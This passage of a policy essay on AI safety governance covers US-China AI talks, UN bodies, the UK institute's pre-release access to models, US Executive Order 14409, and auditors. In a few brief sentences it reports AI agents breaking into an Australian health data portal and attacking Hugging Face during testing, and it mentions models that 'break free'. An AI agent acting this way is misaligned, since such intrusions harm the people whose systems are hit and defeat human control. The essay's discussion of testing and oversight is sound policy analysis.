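VOA reported that by mid-November the channel was not yet operating and the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said they would use the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and share ways of testing advanced AI. Sharing these methods would be a notable step because the two countries don't work together in the Network.

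Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days earlier, the US had tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. The public accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI differ:

- **Bessent** said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).
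- **Trump** said they would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details or dates (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).
- **Xi** called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

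The accounts are compatible, but the Chinese one commits Beijing to less. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version would extend that principle to other major military operations.

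Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Human control could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once, or that they approve every strike separately. An officer who has ten seconds to accept a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

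The Shenzhen meeting produced a shared principle and a promise of more talks. It may still be useful, because officials find it easier to negotiate details once their leaders have endorsed the aim. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Even a working channel would not help countries outside it. An American or Chinese AI agent could just as easily break into a hospital in Nairobi, and Kenya would have no agreed way to receive a warning. The White House doesn't want the dialogue to broaden. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

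### The United Nations

The UN is the obvious forum for countries that belong to neither the Network nor the US-China dialogue. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research each year. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting for governments and others to discuss policy, and the General Assembly planned the first for Geneva in July 2026.

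Their advantage is that every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, including countries that no summit host has invited to a small meeting on frontier risk. The panel can also draw on experts who study labour or discrimination, so it could cover both kinds of neglected subject in the same assessment. Velasco and colleagues wanted AI summit organisers to work regularly with the UN for its legitimacy and with the Network for its technical knowledge.

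The UN bodies have no laboratory and no agreements that let them test unreleased models. If a developer claims that its new model is safe in Arabic, the panel can look for published studies, but it can't run the model with its filters off to check. The Dialogue also can't settle a disagreement between two governments about what a model can do.

The panel therefore depends on other people's tests, so its evidence has the same gaps. If the best-funded institutes mostly test for cyber-attacks and weapons in English, the evidence will be strongest there. The panel can point out that nobody has tested a model in Amharic, but it can't supply the missing results.

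Building a UN laboratory to match Britain's would be slow and expensive, and the US would probably oppose it. Paying for regional testers looks more practical. Zeng and colleagues note that the Secretary-General has already given the General Assembly a report on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. If governments contribute, a small part of the money could pay for the African language tests, which would give the panel new evidence to assess.

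## Can an institute that relies on goodwill keep its access and independence?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them. It was only a request and lasted a few weeks, but the British could do little except lobby. The US centre still got the models, but it lost two directors within months and stopped publishing its reports on model safety.

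### What a voluntary agreement covers

*Voluntary access* is a developer's agreement, not required by law, to let a government body test its models. The two sides have to settle which version the testers get, how long they get it for, whether the developer will switch off any safeguards, and how much the developer will explain. The AI Security Institute said its 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic benefited from "non-public tooling and safeguard details".

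The developer still makes the most important decisions, which are whether to offer a model and when to release it. A developer that doesn't want to refuse outright can hand over a model two days before launch, which may leave enough time to find a serious flaw but not to fix it.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. A crash tester can buy the car, but nobody can buy a model before its release, so an institute that wants to find problems early needs the developer's permission.

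Voluntary access has still produced a lot of testing. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the UK institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, some before release and some after. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers also benefit, because the institute's experts find flaws that criminals might otherwise find first.

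But some developers have withheld access from the beginning. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The MPs thought this broke the agreement made at the Bletchley summit and asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

### Who decides what the public learns

Institutes usually negotiate with developers over what they publish. A developer can reasonably ask to see a draft and request cuts to keep commercial secrets or jailbreak details private, and an institute that wants access to the next model has a reason to agree.

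The same discretion hides companies' refusals to give access. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on the models it tests.

As a result, outsiders cannot tell how unusual the events of September 2026 were. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the Financial Times' claim that no developer had ever withheld a major model from the institute before launch. This seems to conflict with what the MPs found in 2024, unless none of the earlier models counted as major. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the safer claim that Anthropic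 had not done this before.

The institute could easily fix this by publishing a list that states, for each important model, whether the institute got access, when, and with which safeguards off. Once a model was on sale, this would not reveal any attack methods or trade secrets. Some developers would dislike being listed as not having given access, but that would give them a reason to cooperate.

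### How the UK lost access and got it back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September. The UK institute did not receive it, although it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's public release around the same time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote about both models to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he said in the letter that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had Mythos 5.1.

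So Anthropic had not singled out the British. The company said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to bring in more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible. But Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic seemed to have complied so far. Neither company would comment.

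A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, either the US had finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British tested it, or that model was an exception.

The request has a sensible argument behind it. A model very good at finding weaknesses in software will find them in the systems of American hospitals and power companies, and the US government would like to repair those first. Each additional organisation with a copy of the model, or early access to it, is also another place it could leak from.

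The argument is weaker when applied to the UK institute, which tests models and already has experience with sensitive ones. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the British institute has more capacity than the American centre. The White House was in effect asking the better-staffed institute to wait. Even if the American review goes quickly, a developer in a hurry may release the model before the British institute has tested it.

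These models also affect allied countries. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, CNA reported.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. Narayan, the AI minister, announced the next day that Britain would keep its early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says Narayan had lobbied for the change and that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

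Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The restriction probably lasted longer, since the official described it as an existing policy and Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story.

### Needing permission from Washington too

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes testing American models may look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. In his view, a British AI strategy that relies on Britain's AI safety institute for more than another two years is "unserious".

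The reversal is only weak evidence against his prediction, because ministers regained access through personal diplomacy and could lose it again if relations deteriorate or another official takes over the issue. Until 2026 the institute mainly needed to stay on good terms with developers, but now it also needs the White House not to object.

Developers also have difficulty refusing a White House request, because the US government has shown that it can issue orders as well. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including the company's own employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the government cited national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled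 the models for everyone.

The controls ended on 1 July. The University of Surrey noted that, according to legal commentators, export controls had never before restricted a live AI service. Earlier controls had applied to goods such as advanced computer chips. As worded, the order covered British government testers as well as foreign customers.

At the Seoul meeting in July, delegates asked to receive relevant information from the US government earlier, before it took similar steps again. The request was modest. Advance notice would not have given anyone the model, but an institute could at least have planned its work around the lack of access. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reported that Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, was worried about both American and Chinese controls on frontier AI.

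### Executive Order 14409

The American system for reviewing models rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It works in four steps:

1. **Setting the threshold.** The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to create classified tests of advanced cyber abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.
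2. **Classifying the model.** The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold.
3. **Government access.** The government can ask a participating developer for up to 30 days with the model before anyone else outside the company gets it.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer then gives early access to selected organisations, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

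Developers don't have to take part. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The 30 days were a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The difference matters a good deal at the current pace of AI progress. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK institute estimated in February, 90 days is nearly two-thirds of a doubling period and 30 days is about a fifth.

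The US centre does not set the threshold. The signed order added the Commerce Secretary, who heads the centre's parent department, to the officials consulted, but the centre itself could easily end up giving technical advice for a decision that the NSA makes.

Keeping the tests secret has advantages, since other governments would learn from a published test which abilities the US fears most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outside scientists from judging whether the threshold is in the right place. If the NSA sets it too high, a dangerous model will be treated as an ordinary one, and perhaps nobody outside the government will know. The agencies could publish a general description of the abilities that worry them and keep only the tasks secret, much as the UK institute does with its private questions.

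Another difficulty is that the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may be slower than a purely defensive body to share the flaws a model finds.

The public knows even less about how the government has applied the order. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that officials were developing secret safety measures with companies, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". A month later, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to publish its AI security framework. Groups from the left and the right wrote jointly to ask for its release.

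They had a strong case. Outsiders could check the promises companies made in public at Seoul, but if a company breaks a secret promise, only the government can complain, and it may have reasons not to.

### A centre without a permanent director

The centre that should be the main technical voice here spent most of 2026 without stable leadership. Its new director lost the job in April, within days of getting it, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

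In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The centre still put its name to the guidance on control incidents in October and worked with Scale AI on DualChem, but neither made public what its own testers had found in a new American model.

ABC News reported on 8 November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that political staff could tone down or change findings to please the technology industry.

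Others think the arrangement could help, because a small office may get more influence and money if the President's staff pay attention to it. They have a point, since even an excellent report will not stop a dangerous release if nobody in the White House reads it. The centre's formal independence inside the Commerce Department had not brought it much influence or money.

Whether closeness to government does harm probably depends on who controls publication. An institute can brief the President daily and remain credible if everyone knows it will publish its findings on a fixed date, in its own words. A centre that briefs the White House and publishes nothing is much harder to trust, because readers can't tell whether officials suppressed a finding or the test never happened.

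The informality makes this worse because staff nominally work in one office but report to another, so each office can tell Congress to ask the other. If the centre formally belonged to the White House, Congress would at least know whom to question.

### Accountability in Britain

The British institute has had more stable funding and has published more, but Parliament has found it hard to question. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July and got no confirmation until that week. The institute then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. This looks more like disorganisation than concealment, and the institute was dealing with its own July incident at the time. But the institute can't be fined by a regulator or sued by a developer, so it needs Parliament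 to ask it awkward questions.

MPs were also worried about people moving between government and the AI companies. The chair of ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, resigned to take a role at Anthropic. Byrne asked in another letter whether the government would publish its assessment of the move and the measures it had taken to prevent conflicts of interest. He also asked whether it would review the rules for such moves.

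The UK institute, which is separate from ARIA, faces the same problem every time it hires, because developers want to employ the same people who can test frontier models. Banning staff from later joining developers would leave the institute with few applicants, since most specialists would not give up the rest of their career for a government salary. A more practical rule would bar employees from testing the models of a recent employer or of any company with which they are discussing a job.

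### A legal right of access

After the Mythos 5.1 decision, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The UK could pass a law requiring any developer that sells a powerful model in Britain to give it to the institute first.

Mandatory access would stop a developer from refusing the institute access because it disliked the last report, so the institute could publish more frankly. It would also treat companies equally, whereas a voluntary system puts most of the burden on those that cooperate.

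The law would not help much against the US government. If Britain had already required access to Mythos 5 when Lutnick issued his order in June, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments. It would have had to keep the model off the British market, and British testers still wouldn't have seen it. A law based on sales, like the EU's AI Act, would also have little power over a model that its developer offers only to American organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and it did not get Mythos 5.1.

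Compulsion might also make the testing worse. The UK institute's safeguard testing in 2025 relied on close cooperation with OpenAI's staff. A law that requires a company to hand over a model can't easily make the company's engineers helpful. Lawyers would probably attend the meetings, and the company would have a reason to share only what the law required.

These are arguments for writing the law carefully, and perhaps for using it only when voluntary access fails. They don't show that the present system is better. A developer would have more reason to reach an agreement if it knew the institute could legally require access.

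The government has avoided committing itself on whether to give the institute statutory powers. Asked about such powers in July 2025, a minister told the UK Parliament in a written answer that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Narayan defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but would not rule out legislation. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no power to compel a developer, even after the autumn's dispute.

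### Assessors outside the deciding agency

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal to repair the American order without replacing it. The group mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch a mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using *federally funded research and development centres* to assess models. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts, and include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The Defense Department would choose qualified centres, and the security agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Because their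 contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

This would be an improvement because an NSA director who wanted to ignore a finding would have to overrule another organisation's written assessment, and somebody might later ask why.

But the assessors would be independent only of the companies. Their money would still come from the government, largely from the department that includes the NSA. The threshold would stay secret, and the order would still cover only cyber abilities, which leaves out biological weapons and much of the risk of losing control of AI. The assessors would also need some of the 30 days. According to the proposal, the extra time is manageable because the centres are already under contract.

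Its second recommendation, which would cost less, is that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and without public criteria, a company that doesn't get it can't tell whether it failed on security or lacked political connections.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the idea and that Sam Altman had said OpenAI would do the same. A few days earlier, Semafor had reported that Anthropic would give "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI.

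Embedded evaluators can catch problems that ordinary pre-release testing misses. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so an institute that received only the finished model would have examined it too late. An evaluator who works inside the company can see how it trains its models, read internal incident reports and notice if managers ignore a warning.

The company still decides who comes in, what they can see and when they have to leave. Embedded evaluators may start to see things the company's way after months of working beside its engineers. Bank regulators have had the same problem with examiners based in large banks, and rotating staff helps somewhat. More importantly, the agreement should let evaluators publish a short statement without the company's approval, if only to report that they asked for something and didn't get it. Otherwise, the public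 learns about a problem only if the company agrees.

A government institute could supply the evaluators, which would bring public accountability and access to secret intelligence. If the British institute did this, it would face the same American restrictions that apply to any other early access.

### Auditors

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September also relies on outsiders. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. A board committee is useful because the auditor can take complaints to it instead of to the managers under review.

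The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "tremendous self-policing". By November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether companies carried it out. Auditing also differs from testing. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own procedures may give a clean report to a company with bad procedures. Finding out whether a model can take over a network requires running the model on one.

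Companies cannot opt out of mandatory audits, such as those in Illinois. A large developer can hardly avoid doing business in a big American state, so a state law may affect its behaviour everywhere. Such a law would also survive a change in the White House's attitude, unless Congress overrides it. Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in June 2026 that would temporarily block certain state AI laws.

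The remaining problem also occurs in financial auditing, where the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an audit firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Legislators can reduce this problem by having a public body license auditors or assign them to companies, and by protecting auditors who alert the government to a serious danger. They also have to specify what happens after a bad audit, which the draft Great American AI Act would leave to the developer.

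AI safety institutes could help by testing auditors. A firm that claims it can bring out a model's full hacking ability could prove it on a model the institute has already tested. If the firm found far less ability than the institute did, the firm would not be ready for the work.

### Depending less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute should prepare for less reliable early access. They want it to help build a British industry of AI testing companies. The institute's Inspect software would become the common tool, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met the required standard. The government could then hire those firms to test AI systems for critical infrastructure. They also suggest research on verification and on ways to identify and trace AI agents.

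Much of this needs no permission from Washington. The institute can test open-weight models at any time and commercial models on the day they are released. It can also examine AI agents in the places that use them, such as hospitals, which pre-release testing doesn't cover.

They warn against stretching the institute's technical staff and give research funding as an example of work it should avoid. The institute already funds 60 alignment projects, a larger scale than almost anyone else, and would have to give that up to follow the advice. The advice also doesn't make up for losing access to models before release, since a test on release day comes too late for developers to fix a serious flaw before the public has the model.
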